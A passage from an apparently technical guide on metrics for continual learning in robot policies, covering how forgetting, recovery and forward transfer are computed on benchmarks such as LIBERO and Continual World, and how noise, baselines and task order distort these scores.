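| Average over all tasks (Wołczyk and colleagues) | 5.5 | How far is AVG below learned success? |
| Fall from best earlier score (Chaudhry and colleagues) | 8.7 | How far is the policy below the best it has done? |
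| Average over later stages (LIBERO) | 6.0, or 4.5 if the last task counts as zero | How much lower was success, on average, during the rest of the sequence? |
| Average of entries below the diagonal (Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues) | 5.7 | The same, with more weight on the earliest tasks |
| Isolated forgetting, without rescaling (*CORA*) | 3.7 | Which later task caused the change? |

NBT from the last row is a sensible default, because it needs only the diagonal and the last row and fits the identity with AVG. The LIBERO version is better for a robot that keeps working while it learns, since even a temporary loss of skill then harms its work. A paper should print the formula it uses, because the values in the table range from 3.7 to 8.7 for a single run, a wider gap than the one between many competing methods. Task order can also change these values.

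### When a policy has little to lose

A policy can't lose more success on a task than it had just after training on it, so a policy that learned little may appear to forget little. Hu and colleagues tested a small network with 12 million parameters on the five LIBERO-Spatial tasks. Its NBT was 11.4 points, compared with 78.7 for the supervised VLA model, but its final AVG was also lower, at 13.1% compared with 29.9%. The small network had started at 66.8%, and by the identity, its learned success was only 22.2%. Most of the decline happened before the network finished training on each task, and NBT measures only changes after that point.

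Liu and colleagues propose a normalised NBT, which divides each drop in success rate by the success rate just after training. Falls from 90% to zero and from 40% to zero then both count as 1.0, or complete forgetting. They developed it for their results on LIBERO-Long, which they call LIBERO-10. The table compares GR00T N1.5, a VLA model with about three billion parameters, with BC-Transformer, a network with about 15 million parameters and no robot pretraining. All figures except the number of stored samples are percentages or percentage points.

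| Stored samples per task | Model | Learned success | NBT | NBT ÷ learned success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | GR00T N1.5 | 85.1 | 76.6 | 90% |
| 10 | BC-Transformer | 36.7 | 33.9 | 92% |
| 100 | GR00T N1.5 | 85.4 | 52.5 | 61% |
| 100 | BC-Transformer | 40.3 | 38.2 | 95% |
| 1,000 | GR00T N1.5 | 82.0 | 5.9 | 7% |
| 1,000 | BC-Transformer | 37.6 | 19.2 | 51% |

The last column divides one published average by another. This only approximates normalised NBT, because Liu and colleagues divide task by task before averaging, but it still changes how the models compare. With 10 stored samples, GR00T lost more than twice as many points as the small network, but both lost about nine-tenths of their learned success. With 100 samples, GR00T still lost more points but kept about two-fifths of its learned success, while the small network kept a twentieth.

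Normalised NBT excludes tasks with a success rate of zero after training, and it becomes erratic when that rate is close to zero. If a policy succeeds in two of 50 episodes just after training and four of 50 at the end, its normalised loss is −100%, and one such task could dominate the average. Normalised NBT also doesn't correct for poor learning when a policy improves on old tasks. Liu and colleagues compared pretrained Pi0 with a version trained from scratch, with 1,000 stored samples per task. Averaged over three suites, NBT was slightly better for the version trained from scratch, at −3.9 points compared with −3.2, although its learned success was 65.5%, against 86.3% for the pretrained model. Dividing by learned success would widen the apparent advantage of the version trained from scratch.

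Learned success should therefore always be reported alongside NBT. Chaudhry and colleagues make a similar comparison using intransigence, which is the score of a reference model trained on all the data so far minus the model's score just after training. A method that barely changes the weights will have low forgetting but high intransigence.

For a policy that starts with skills, dividing each loss by the task's gain over row 0 can also help. In the worked matrix, tasks A, B and C each gained 40 points by the end of their own training, then lost 10, 6 and 6 points, or 25%, 15% and 15% of their gains. A value above 100% means the policy ended below its starting level. This ratio is also unstable when the gain is small, so it should be reported alongside the raw losses.

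### Noise and cancellation

Taking the best of several noisy scores inflates measured forgetting. With 50 episodes per test, a policy that never forgets and succeeds 80% of the time on every task it has learned would have a measured NBT of zero on average. But its average drop from the best earlier score would be about 3.5 points in a sequence of five tasks and 5.7 points in a sequence of ten, even if only tests after learning count. Longer sequences seem to cause more forgetting here because their earliest tasks have more scores to choose from. Running 200 episodes per test halves this bias.

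Choosing the best checkpoint causes a related bias in NBT. *LIBERO* (2023) keeps the best checkpoint saved during training on each task, and *Dynamic Mixture* does the same, taking the earliest if several tie. In the earlier example of five equally good checkpoints, selection made NBT 6.6 points too high. Selection raises learned success by the same amount, but it raises AVG by only 0.7 points in a sequence of ten tasks, because only one of AVG's ten entries comes from a selected score. AVG is therefore safer for comparing papers with different checkpoint rules. It is also less noisy, with a standard error of 2.5 points for five tasks at 80% success and 50 episodes per test, compared with 4.0 for NBT.

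An average near zero can mean that nothing changed, or that gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others. Wołczyk and colleagues saw no gains on old tasks, so cancellation had little effect on their averages. Pretrained models sometimes improve on old tasks, though. With 1,000 stored samples per task, Pi0 had an NBT of −6.8 points on LIBERO-Long, which is an average improvement, but some tasks could still have got worse.

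Reporting the average loss and the average gain separately solves this, if the evaluator separates losses from gains before averaging. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues split backward transfer into "remembering" and "positive backward transfer" only after averaging, so a run can never show both forgetting and improvement. On the worked matrix their average is −5.7 points, so remembering is 0.943 and positive backward transfer is zero, although task A was 4 points above its learned score after training on C. Even a correct split needs a baseline for noise, because with 50 episodes per test the average loss and the average gain will each be about 3.2 points when nothing has changed.

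Changes can also cancel within a single task. If a policy succeeds from 40 of 50 starting positions in both tests, its loss is zero, even if it has lost ten positions and gained ten others. Comparing results position by position reveals these changes, but some may be due to chance. A policy with an 80% chance of success from every position would, on average, lose eight positions and gain eight between two tests with no training in between. Testing the same checkpoint twice shows how many changes to expect from chance. If the policy and simulator are deterministic, that number is zero, and all ten losses reflect a change in the policy.

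### Whether a lost skill can be recovered

A relearning test measures how much training a policy needs to recover an old skill, which its success rate can't show. According to *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in AI*, relearning dates back to Hermann Ebbinghaus as psychology's first formal measure of forgetting, and Hetherington and Seidenberg first applied it to catastrophic forgetting in 1989. In the simplest version, the researcher trains a network to mastery on one task, then on another, then on the first again, and compares the two learning times for the first task.

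Liu and colleagues adapted this test to Pi0. They used the smallest replay store, with 10 samples per task, so that the model would forget heavily. Pi0 has a vision-language backbone, which processes the camera images and the instruction, and an action head, which produces the movements. To locate the forgetting, they saved the model after one task and again after the next. They then paired each version's backbone with the other's action head and tested both combinations on the earlier task. Both did worse than the model saved just after that task but better than the model saved after the next one. In all four suites, using the later backbone caused a larger drop than using the later action head, so most of the forgetting was in the backbone.

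They then retrained on the earlier task, starting from the backbone that had learned the next one and using the same demonstrations and training settings as the first time. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to regain its original peak success, as a share of the original training.

| Suite | Pi0 | BC-Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 6.6% | 136% |
| LIBERO-Object | 6.7% | 180% |
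| LIBERO-Goal | 6.2% | 33% |
| LIBERO-Long | 10.5% | 187% |

Pi0 originally trained for 10,000 steps per task and took roughly 600 to 1,050 steps to recover. LIBERO-Goal was the only suite on which the small network recovered faster than it had first learned.

The experiment doesn't fully establish that Pi0 had kept the old task. By the time of retraining, the backbone had also learned another task from the same suite, which might help it learn any similar task faster. A stricter test would include a model trained on the tasks before and after the old one, but never on the old one. If that model learned the old task just as quickly, the speed would come from general practice. The small network's slow recovery suggests that practice on related tasks isn't always enough for fast learning, but it isn't evidence of how much a pretrained model would benefit.

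Liu and colleagues measured recovery by retraining on demonstrations, which supply correct actions from the first step. Recovery is harder to measure with reinforcement learning, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. A policy whose success rate has fallen to zero may therefore need many episodes to find its first success and very few updates after that. The evaluator should record the episodes before the first success separately from the updates after it, or retrain briefly on demonstrations if they are available. Either test should use a copy of the policy, so that retraining doesn't affect the rest of the sequence.

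Fast recovery is useful only if someone can retrain the robot on the old task before it needs the skill again. The strict form of continual reinforcement learning does not allow this retraining during the sequence. If the robot must perform an old task without warning, only its current success rate matters. When retraining is possible, the evaluator can report NBT along with the number of episodes or training steps needed to retrain on each old task.

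## Computing forward transfer: a head start or faster learning

Researchers measure forward transfer, the effect of earlier training on a later task, at two different times. Before-training forward transfer (FWT) measures a head start, which is how much earlier training changes the policy's success on a task before it trains on that task. Learning-speed forward transfer compares how quickly the policy then learns the task with how quickly it would have learned it without the earlier training. *Lifelong Learning using Eigentasks* (2020) associates positive forward transfer with both a better start and a need for fewer samples. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other, so a reported forward transfer of 0.2 is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which formula produced it.

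### Success before training

Before-training FWT is an average over every task except the first:

FWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ (S_{j−1,j} − S_{0,j}), summed over j = 2 to T.

S_{j−1,j} is the success rate on task j in the last test before the policy trains on it. In the worked matrix, success rose from 50% to 56% on task B, from 30% to 42% on C and from 60% to 66% on D, so FWT is (6 + 12 + 6)/3 = 8.0 percentage points. If each rate came from 50 separate episodes, the standard error of FWT would be 5.6 points, so this gain could be due to chance.

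Hu and colleagues use this formula. For sequential fine-tuning, they report an FWT of 3.9 points on LIBERO-Spatial (standard error 1.5), 7.1 on LIBERO-Object (0.8) and 0.5 on LIBERO-Long (0.1). All the seeds share the same row 0, so the standard errors leave out any error in that row, and the 0.1 can't be used to judge how accurate the 0.5 is.

Definitions of forward transfer differ in the baseline they subtract. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, who proposed the formula, subtract the accuracy of the randomly initialised network, and *CORA* subtracts the score of a random, untrained policy. This baseline is the same as row 0 for an agent that starts from random weights, but very different for a pretrained VLA model. A VLA model with random weights would almost never succeed, so the baseline would be about zero. Subtracting zero in the worked matrix would give (56 + 42 + 66)/3 = 54.7 points, most of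 it due to pretraining. Subtracting the base policy's success, as Hu and colleagues do, leaves only the effect of the sequence.

The original version of *CORA* also counts more entries. It compares the starting score on each task with the score after every earlier task, while Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use only the last test before training on the task. With the base policy as the baseline and without *CORA*'s rescaling, the six changes in the worked matrix are 6 for B, 0 and 12 for C, and −2, 0 and 6 for D. They average 3.7 points, compared with 8.0 when only the last test before each task counts.

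Shared test environments can also inflate the score. In MiniHack, a sequence of 15 navigation tasks that is one of *CORA*'s benchmarks, three test environments each serve two training tasks. Before the agent starts the second task of such a pair, it has already trained on a task with the same test. Transfer between these tasks was high, as expected. An evaluator should check for shared tests before treating a high FWT as evidence of general ability.

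The measure also assumes that the policy can attempt a task it has never trained on. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato identified tasks by number and warned against expecting much positive transfer of this kind, because a number, unlike a written instruction, gives no information about what the new task requires. In *Continual World*, Wołczyk and colleagues give each task its own output layer, the part of the network that produces the actions. An untrained output layer performs poorly even when the rest of the network is useful for the new task, so before-training FWT would miss most of the transfer.

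### The area under the learning curve

Wołczyk and colleagues measure learning speed instead. A learning curve plots success on a task against the number of training steps on it. The area under the curve (AUC), divided by the length of training, is the average success rate while the agent was learning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The evaluator also trains a separate agent on the same task alone, for the same number of steps, and calls its area AUC^b. For task i,

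FT_i = (AUC_i − AUC_i^b) / (1 − AUC_i^b).

The denominator is the largest possible improvement, so a score of 1 means perfect success from the first step. A score of 0 means earlier training did not change the area, and a negative score means it reduced the area.

Suppose an agent that learns a task alone improves in a straight line from 0 to 80% over the whole training budget. The area under its curve is 0.40. Another agent, which has already learned several tasks, improves in a straight line from 0 to 80% in half the budget and then stays there. Its area is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.60, so its forward transfer is (0.60 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.33. Before-training FWT and learned success would both miss this difference, because both agents start at zero and finish at 80%.

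A higher start or a higher finish also increases the area, so it doesn't measure speed alone. In the same example, an agent that started at 80% and never improved would score (0.80 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.67, twice the score of the agent that learned quickly. To measure speed itself, an evaluator can also report how long each agent takes to reach a fixed success rate. The agent trained alone reaches 70% success after 88% of the budget, and the experienced agent reaches it after 44%.

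The main drawback is that the single-task reference runs take about as much training as the sequence itself when no tasks repeat, which is why *CORA* uses before-training scores instead. The first task of the sequence can serve as its own reference, so the five LIBERO-Spatial tasks would need four more runs of 10,240 episodes each, on top of the 51,200 in the sequence. Comparing several methods reduces the extra training per method, since they can share one set of reference runs if they use the same learning algorithm and settings.

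Hu and colleagues may already have run something close to these references. If each task's add-on weights start fresh, their parameter-isolation results measure how well the base policy does when it learns each task alone. The table compares these results with sequential fine-tuning, with learned success calculated from AVG and NBT.

| Suite | Before-training FWT | Learned success in sequence | Learned success with isolated weights | Difference |
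|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 3.9 | 81.4 | 79.6 | 1.8 |
| LIBERO-Object | 7.1 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 1.6 |
| LIBERO-Long | 0.5 | 87.9 | 88.4 | −0.5 |

The differences in the last column are small enough to be mostly noise. On LIBERO-Object, a head start of 7 points had largely disappeared by the end of training on each task. The policy may still have learned faster in between, but only the learning curves would show that.

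### When the two measures disagree

Before-training FWT and learning-speed forward transfer can have opposite signs. In a hypothetical example, the base policy starts at 20% on a new task. When trained on that task alone, it climbs steadily to 90% halfway through the training budget and stays there. Two other policies have trained on earlier tasks.

| Policy | Success before training | Progress during training | Area | Before-training FWT | Learning-speed forward transfer |
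|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 20% | 90% after half the budget | 0.725 | – | – |
| Policy X | 40% | 60% at the end | 0.50 | +20 points | −0.82 |
| Policy Y | 10% | 90% after a fifth of the budget | 0.82 | −10 points | +0.35 |

Policy X could be trained with a method that restricts changes to its weights. It learned something useful from the earlier tasks, but now it can hardly learn anything new. Policy Y might have just learned to close a drawer and now has to open one. At first it pushes the drawer and does worse than the base policy, but it can already find the handle and only has to learn to pull.

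On LIBERO-Object, EWC's result resembled Policy X's. Hu and colleagues report that EWC had the highest FWT of any method on that suite, at 10.0 points, but its learned success was 82.7%, about 10 points below the method with isolated weights. Someone choosing by FWT alone would have picked EWC, even though it was one of the weakest learners.

### Scores without a baseline

*LIBERO* computes FWT by testing the policy on the current task at 11 checkpoints, from the start of training on that task to epoch 50, and averaging the scores. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) Before averaging, the best checkpoint's score replaces all later scores. The average is the area under a learning curve, much like AUC_i in *Continual World*, but *LIBERO* doesn't subtract a single-task reference from it.

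The missing reference matters less when two methods train the same network on the same tasks, because both would have the same reference. On LIBERO-Object, sequential fine-tuning scored 0.78, replay 0.67, PackNet 0.60 and EWC 0.56. The researchers concluded that methods for preventing forgetting hurt forward transfer. The scores suggest that these methods slow learning, but they can't show whether earlier tasks helped or hindered any of the four.

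Comparisons between different networks are much weaker. With replay on the same suite, a network that tracks past observations with a recurrent layer scored 0.30 and one that uses a transformer scored 0.67, but the recurrent network may learn every task more slowly, including the first.

Later papers on the same benchmark have changed the formula further. *LiMoDE* (2026) computes FWT from the maximum success rate, and *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* uses learned success. At least six different quantities therefore go by the name of forward transfer:

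| Source | What it averages | What it subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | Score just before training on each task | Score of the randomly initialised network |
| Hu and colleagues | Success just before training on each task | Success of the base policy |
| *CORA*, original version | Score after each earlier task, rescaled | Score of the untrained policy |
| Wołczyk and colleagues | Area under the learning curve, normalised | Area when the task is trained alone |
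| *LIBERO* | Success at 11 checkpoints during training | Nothing |
| *LiMoDE* | Maximum success rate | Nothing |
| *Memory Anchors* | Success just after training | Nothing |

### What Continual World's scores include

Wołczyk and colleagues built *Continual World* from ten tasks in Meta-World, a simulated set of robot-arm tasks such as closing a window or pushing an object to a target. They chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard to learn in one million steps. The main sequence goes through all ten twice. The agent receives 12 numbers giving the positions of its gripper and the objects, instead of images. They typically used 20 seeds, and one run of the full sequence took about 100 hours without a graphics processor.

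The agent learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that jointly trains an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate how much reward those actions will bring. SAC stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. Each time the task changes, the researchers empty the buffer, and the agent takes random actions for the first 10,000 steps of the new task.

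The agent is tested for ten episodes on each task every 20,000 steps. A learning curve of one million steps therefore pools about 500 episodes, so the area under it is less noisy than the result of a single 50-episode test.

#### Easy tasks count for more

Dividing by 1 − AUC^b gives easy tasks disproportionate weight. If an agent never succeeds during training, its area is zero and its score is −AUC^b/(1 − AUC^b). One method in *Continual World* scored −2.92 both times it trained on the task "push" and −0.24 both times on "shelf-place". These look like the scores for complete failure. If so, an agent trained on each task alone averages about 74% success while learning "push" but only 19% on "shelf-place", and complete failure lowers the score twelve times as much on the easier task.

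Gains are distorted too. An increase of 0.10 in area adds 0.39 to the score on "push" and 0.12 on "shelf-place".

This can dominate an average. EWC's mean forward transfer over the 20 stages, calculated from the published task scores, is about −0.19, but it would be −0.06 without the two visits to "push", which scored −0.81 and −1.83. An evaluator can limit the problem by averaging the areas over all tasks before normalising, or by also reporting the plain difference in area.

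#### The first task as a check

Forward transfer on the first task should be zero, since the agent has learned nothing before it. *Continual World* includes this task in its average. The published scores for it are 0.13 for sequential fine-tuning (90% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20), −0.49 for PackNet, and 0.43 for Perfect Memory, which stores all past experience.

These numbers can't reflect transfer, so they must come from chance or from differences between the methods' training and the reference runs. For example, Perfect Memory used batches of 512 samples instead of the standard 128. It is more sensible to leave the first task out of the average, but its score is still worth reporting, because a value far from zero is a sign that the scores for later tasks may contain the same kind of error.

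#### Training twice on the same task

Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents twice on the same task to measure how much the empty buffer and random exploration reduce transfer. An agent that kept its skill should have very high forward transfer, but in the standard set-up forward transfer averaged only 0.38 over ten tasks.

| Set-up for the second round of training | Average forward transfer | "Push" | "Shelf-place" |
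|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: new output layer, empty buffer, random exploration | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| Same output layer | 0.38 | −0.03 | 0.23 |
| Same output layer, buffer kept | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Same output layer, no random exploration | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

On "push", the standard set-up suggests that having already learned the task does not help, but keeping the buffer raises the score to 0.64. Random exploration does little harm to the reference agent, which has no skill to lose, so the score in the standard set-up also reflects the harm that restarting the algorithm does to the trained agent. The robot would suffer the same harm in deployment if it restarted in the same way.

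### Which parts of the agent carry transfer

Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, separated these effects. For each of the 100 ordered pairs of the ten *Continual World* tasks, they trained an agent on the first task, then carried over only some of its parts to the second and reinitialized the rest. They repeated this with ten random seeds.

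| Carried over from the first task | Average forward transfer |
|---|---|
| Actor | 0.06 |
| Exploration with the old policy | 0.09 |
| Critic | 0.20 |
| Actor and critic | 0.27 |
| All three | 0.35 |

The critic contributed most, at 0.20. The three separate contributions sum to 0.35 (0.06 + 0.09 + 0.20), close to the transfer measured when all three were carried over together. In that case, transfer was clearly positive for 70 pairs and clearly negative for one.

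The two kinds of forward transfer can also disagree because the critic helps only during training. It plays no part in choosing actions in a test, so before-training FWT can't detect what it has learned. The result may not apply to the VLA experiments, because GRPO, the algorithm Hu and colleagues used, has no critic.

The critic also has to keep learning. When Wołczyk and colleagues carried it over but froze everything except its output layer, forward transfer averaged −1.29 and was negative for all 100 pairs. Reusing frozen features made learning much worse here, although it is common in image recognition.

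Changing only the exploration method could change the sign of forward transfer. In the 20-stage sequence, EWC's forward transfer was −0.14 with random exploration. The researchers then had the agent try each of its old policies on the new task and use the best one to collect its first 10,000 steps of experience. This affected only the first 1% of training on each task, but EWC's forward transfer rose to 0.28 and its final average success rose from 60% to 71%. PackNet's forward transfer rose only from 0.18 to 0.23.

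ClonEx-SAC combines this exploration with behavioural cloning, which trains the actor to imitate saved outputs of its earlier versions. It does not constrain the critic. The method reached a forward transfer of 0.54 and a final success rate of 87%, compared with 80% for PackNet.

In *COOM*, Tomilin, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested ClonEx-SAC on tasks in the video game Doom, where the agent learns from images. They used the same learning-speed formula but left out the first task. Averaged over five sequences, ClonEx-SAC's forward transfer was 0.06, below PackNet's 0.13 and sequential fine-tuning's 0.17. On one sequence of eight tasks with different goals, it scored 0.27, slightly better than both. Its large advantage in *Continual World* seems to depend on the tasks or on the small network that learned them.

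On the most difficult sequence in *COOM*, final scores were so low that every method's forward transfer fell between −0.01 and 0.08. When neither the experienced agent nor the reference learns much, the areas under both learning curves are close to zero, so forward transfer near zero is weak evidence that the tasks have nothing in common.

### When protection against forgetting lowers the score

*Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) argues that measures of forward transfer should not penalize a method for restricting new learning to protect old skills. A network may hold much useful knowledge and still get a low learning-speed score because the method keeps it from changing.

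One proposed method tests a copy of the network. Before training on the next task, the evaluator freezes the copy's features (the internal descriptions it computes from an image) and uses them to train a temporary classifier on a few examples from each new class. The classifier's accuracy on the new task's test images is the forward-transfer score. The evaluator then discards the copy and the classifier and continues the sequence with the original network.

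Chen and colleagues applied this to image classification, using between 5 and 100 examples per class. Networks that forgot less generally transferred better, the opposite of the trade-off that *Continual World* suggests. The pattern held when they retrained the whole copy instead of freezing its features. In one exception, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large image collection, a method that forgot more of the sequence transferred best. That method had also kept more of its accuracy on ImageNet, so they see the result as support for the broader claim that retaining old knowledge helps.

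The evidence that forgetting less causes better transfer is weaker. The two methods that usually did best on both measures could reuse all the data from earlier tasks. Training on this more varied data may have reduced forgetting and, separately, improved the features they learned.

Their criticism applies to *Continual World*'s formula but not to before-training FWT. They list Lopez-Paz and Ranzato among those who score a task after training on it, but Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula uses the test just before training. Whether the restrictions should count depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Someone deploying a robot with EWC needs to know how fast it will learn under EWC. If the network will instead be adapted later without those restrictions, the copy test is a closer measure of how much the network will help.

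A version for reinforcement learning would train a copy of the current policy on the next task for a short, fixed number of episodes with no protection against forgetting, then do the same with a copy of the base policy. All of each copy's weights should be trainable, because the frozen critic did so badly. With 1,024 episodes per copy, a tenth of the per-task budget in LIBERO-Spatial, the four later tasks would take 8,192 episodes, equal to 16% of the training in the sequence.

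### Choosing a version

Learning-speed forward transfer is the better choice for agents that start from random weights, because their success on a task before they train on it is often close to zero, whatever they have learned from earlier tasks. The reference runs should use the same algorithm, network and settings as the sequence. The evaluator should leave the first task out of the average and state what happens to the replay buffer and to exploration when the task changes.

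For a pretrained model that follows written instructions, before-training FWT against the base policy is a better starting point. It needs no extra training but requires large tests. With success rates near 50% and four later tasks, 200 episodes per test leave a standard error of about 2.5 points. Learned success should be reported with it, because a policy can start well and then fail to learn. If there is enough compute for single-task references, they should start from the base policy. Comparing against references trained from random weights would count the benefits of pretraining as transfer from the task sequence.

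A paper should state which formula it uses and list the task order, because both measures can change when the same tasks are learned in a different order.

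## Why forward transfer changes with the order of tasks

Two evaluators who train the same policy on the same tasks in different orders can get different values of before-training FWT, even if they measure every success rate exactly. Part of the difference comes from the formula, which leaves out the first task and scores each of the others only just before the policy trains on it. The effect of training on task A on the success rate for task B therefore counts only if A comes before B. Ten tasks have 90 such one-way effects, and 45 of them count in any given order.

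### A three-task model

An invented example, separate from the worked matrix, shows how much task order can matter. Let g(i,j) be the percentage-point change in success rate on task j from training on task i before the policy has trained on j.

| Policy trains on | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 12 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 9 |
| C | 0 | −3 | – |

Assume also that effects add up. After training on A and B, in either order, success on C has changed by 6 + 9 = 15 points. Then

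FWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ g(i,j), summed over all pairs in which i comes before j.

| Order | Gain on second task | Gain on third task | FWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 6 + 9 = 15 | 13.5 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 12 − 3 = 9 | 7.5 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 9 + 6 = 15 | 8.5 |
| B, C, A | 9 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 5.5 |
| C, A, B | 0 | −3 + 12 = 9 | 4.5 |
| C, B, A | −3 | 0 + 2 = 2 | −0.5 |

The first row alone would suggest strong positive transfer, and the last row alone would suggest slight harm. Putting A first raises the score because the score then includes all the gains the other tasks get from A and excludes the small gains A gets from them.

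Swapping two neighbouring tasks changes only one term in the sum. Going from A, B, C to B, A, C replaces g(A,B) = 12 with g(B,A) = 2, so FWT falls by 10/2 = 5 points. In this model, order matters only because transfer is asymmetric. If g(i,j) equalled g(j,i) for every pair, all six orders would give the same FWT.

### An order and its reverse

In this model, the FWT values of any order and its reverse have an average of G/(2(T − 1)), where G is the sum of all the effects g(i,j). For each pair of tasks, i comes before j in one order and j comes before i in the other, so the two runs together count g(i,j) once and g(j,i) once, and their FWT values add up to G/(T − 1). Since every order can be paired with its reverse, G/(2(T − 1)) is also the mean FWT over all orders.

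Here G is 26, so the mean is 26/4 = 6.5. The pairs 13.5 and −0.5, 7.5 and 5.5, and 8.5 and 4.5 all average 6.5. If effects were additive, two runs would be enough to estimate the mean over all orders, even for ten tasks, which have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

For a task X outside the sequence, the total change by the end is g(A,X) + g(B,X) + g(C,X), which is the same in every order. This is the main argument for also measuring held-out success, but it relies on the same assumption.

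A single run measures forward transfer only from earlier tasks to later ones. The entries below the diagonal of the success matrix show how later tasks affect earlier ones, but only after the policy has trained on the earlier ones, so they can't substitute for forward transfer in the reverse order. In the worked matrix, success on A fell during training on B, but training on B first might have raised success on A above the base policy's 40%.

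An evaluator can measure the missing effects by training a separate copy of the base policy on each task and testing every copy on all the tasks. One run per task is enough, because testing a copy measures its task's effect on all the others. Single-task runs used as references for learning-speed forward transfer can serve as these copies if they started from the base policy. The evaluator can then add up the effects to predict FWT for any order, and check the prediction against the FWT measured for the order actually trained.

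### Order dependence in other metrics

Backward transfer formulas depend on order too. NBT leaves out the last task, and some versions give the remaining tasks very unequal weights. *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) averages the change on all earlier tasks after each stage, then averages over stages. With four tasks, the first task supplies the only comparison after stage two, half of the comparisons after stage three and a third after stage four. The score just after training on the first task therefore has a weight of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 11/18. The second task has a weight of 5/18, the third has 2/18, and the last task has no weight.

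The models used supervised learning to forecast where road users would move. When the sequence began with the smallest data set, the average error in the first stage was 21.5 metres. Almost any later training improved on that, so backward transfer looked excellent. The weight of 11/18 made the poor start look like a large benefit from later tasks.

Experimenters can also choose the order of tasks to improve performance. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence Transferability and Task Order Selection in Continual Learning*, define a measure for image classifiers that resembles FWT. Just before the model trains on each task after the first, the measure estimates how well the model would transfer to that task, and it then averages these estimates. Across random orders, this measure correlated with final average accuracy, and a method based on the same idea selected orders that did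 better than random ones. But the measure subtracts no baseline, so putting an easy task first could lower the score even if nothing transfers, because that task is left out of the average.

### Transfer between pairs of tasks

Real tasks can be at least as asymmetric as the invented ones. For *Continual World*, Wołczyk and colleagues measured transfer for all 100 ordered pairs of the benchmark's ten robot tasks, including each task paired with itself. They trained an agent on the first task, fine-tuned it on the second, and computed learning-speed forward transfer. The average score was 0.28. Training on "push" first gave a score of 0.81 on "peg-unplug-side", but the reverse order gave −0.28, the lowest of the 100 scores.

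Forward transfer depended more on the second task than on the first. Some tasks benefit from almost any earlier training, while others benefit from almost none. Averaged over all first tasks, transfer ranged from −0.05 when the second task was "push" to 0.59 when it was "push-back", with a standard deviation of 0.21 across second tasks. Averaged over all second tasks, transfer ranged only from 0.20 to 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.07 across first tasks.

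This makes the choice of first task important. Suppose each task had its average transfer from the matrix, whatever came before it. The other nine tasks would average 0.32 if the sequence started with "push" and 0.25 if it started with "push-back", even though the agent would be equally good at transfer in both cases.

Wołczyk and colleagues used the matrix to choose the benchmark's tasks and their order, because they wanted transfer to vary widely. The standard order may therefore not be typical of all possible orders.

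They also used the matrix to estimate how much transfer a good agent should achieve. Their reference forward transfer, RT, assumes that an agent that remembers everything useful should learn each task at least as fast as one fine-tuned from the best single earlier task:

RT = (1/N) Σ max FT(t_j, t_i), summed over i = 2 to N, with the maximum over all j < i.

FT(t_j, t_i) is the matrix entry for training on t_j and then t_i. For the full sequence of 20 stages, RT is 0.46, more than twice the 0.20 that sequential fine-tuning achieved. An agent could exceed RT by combining knowledge from several earlier tasks, but RT is also somewhat too high because it takes the maximum of several noisy scores.

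RT also changes with order, because it counts only transfer from earlier tasks. Calculated from the published matrix, RT for one pass through the ten tasks is about 0.43 in the benchmark's order and about 0.33 in the reverse order. A forward transfer of 0.30 would be well below RT in the benchmark's order but close to it in the reverse order. Reporting RT next to the measured score makes results from different orders easier to compare, but calculating RT requires the whole pairwise matrix.

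### When effects do not add up

Additivity can fail because success can't rise above 100%, which shrinks gains near the top, or because two tasks teach the same skill. If training on both A and B raised success on C by only 9 points instead of 15, the order A, B, C would have an FWT of 10.5, and its average with the reverse order would be 5.0. The orders A, C, B and B, C, A would still average 6.5, and the mean over all six orders would be 5.5, so averaging a single order with its reverse would no longer give the all-order mean.

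Overlap of this kind would not make success on an outside task depend on order, as long as the combined gain is the same whichever task came first. But order would matter if training on B made the agent forget something useful it had learned from A.

Wołczyk and colleagues tested this with eight sequences of three tasks, A, then B, then C, chosen so that A helped C more than B did. The table gives learning-speed forward transfer on C under sequential fine-tuning. The "Sum" column shows the transfer expected if the separate effects of A and B on C simply added together.

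| A, B, C | From A alone | From B alone | Sum | From A, then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, window-close, hammer | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.14 |
| Hammer, window-close, faucet-close | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Stick-pull, push-back, push-wall | 0.21 | −0.15 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Push-wall, shelf-place, push-back | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Faucet-close, shelf-place, push-back | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
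| Stick-pull, peg-unplug-side, stick-pull | 0.42 | −0.02 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Window-close, handle-press-side, peg-unplug-side | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Faucet-close, shelf-place, peg-unplug-side | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Mean | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

The intervening task reduced mean transfer from 0.57 to 0.40, and nearly all of the loss came from four of the eight sequences. In the second row, hammer and window-close each helped with faucet-close when trained alone, but together they gave almost no benefit, which could not be predicted by adding their separate effects.

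The scores for A alone come from the same matrix that the researchers used to select the sequences, so selection probably inflates them a little. This inflation is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.64 to 0.06.

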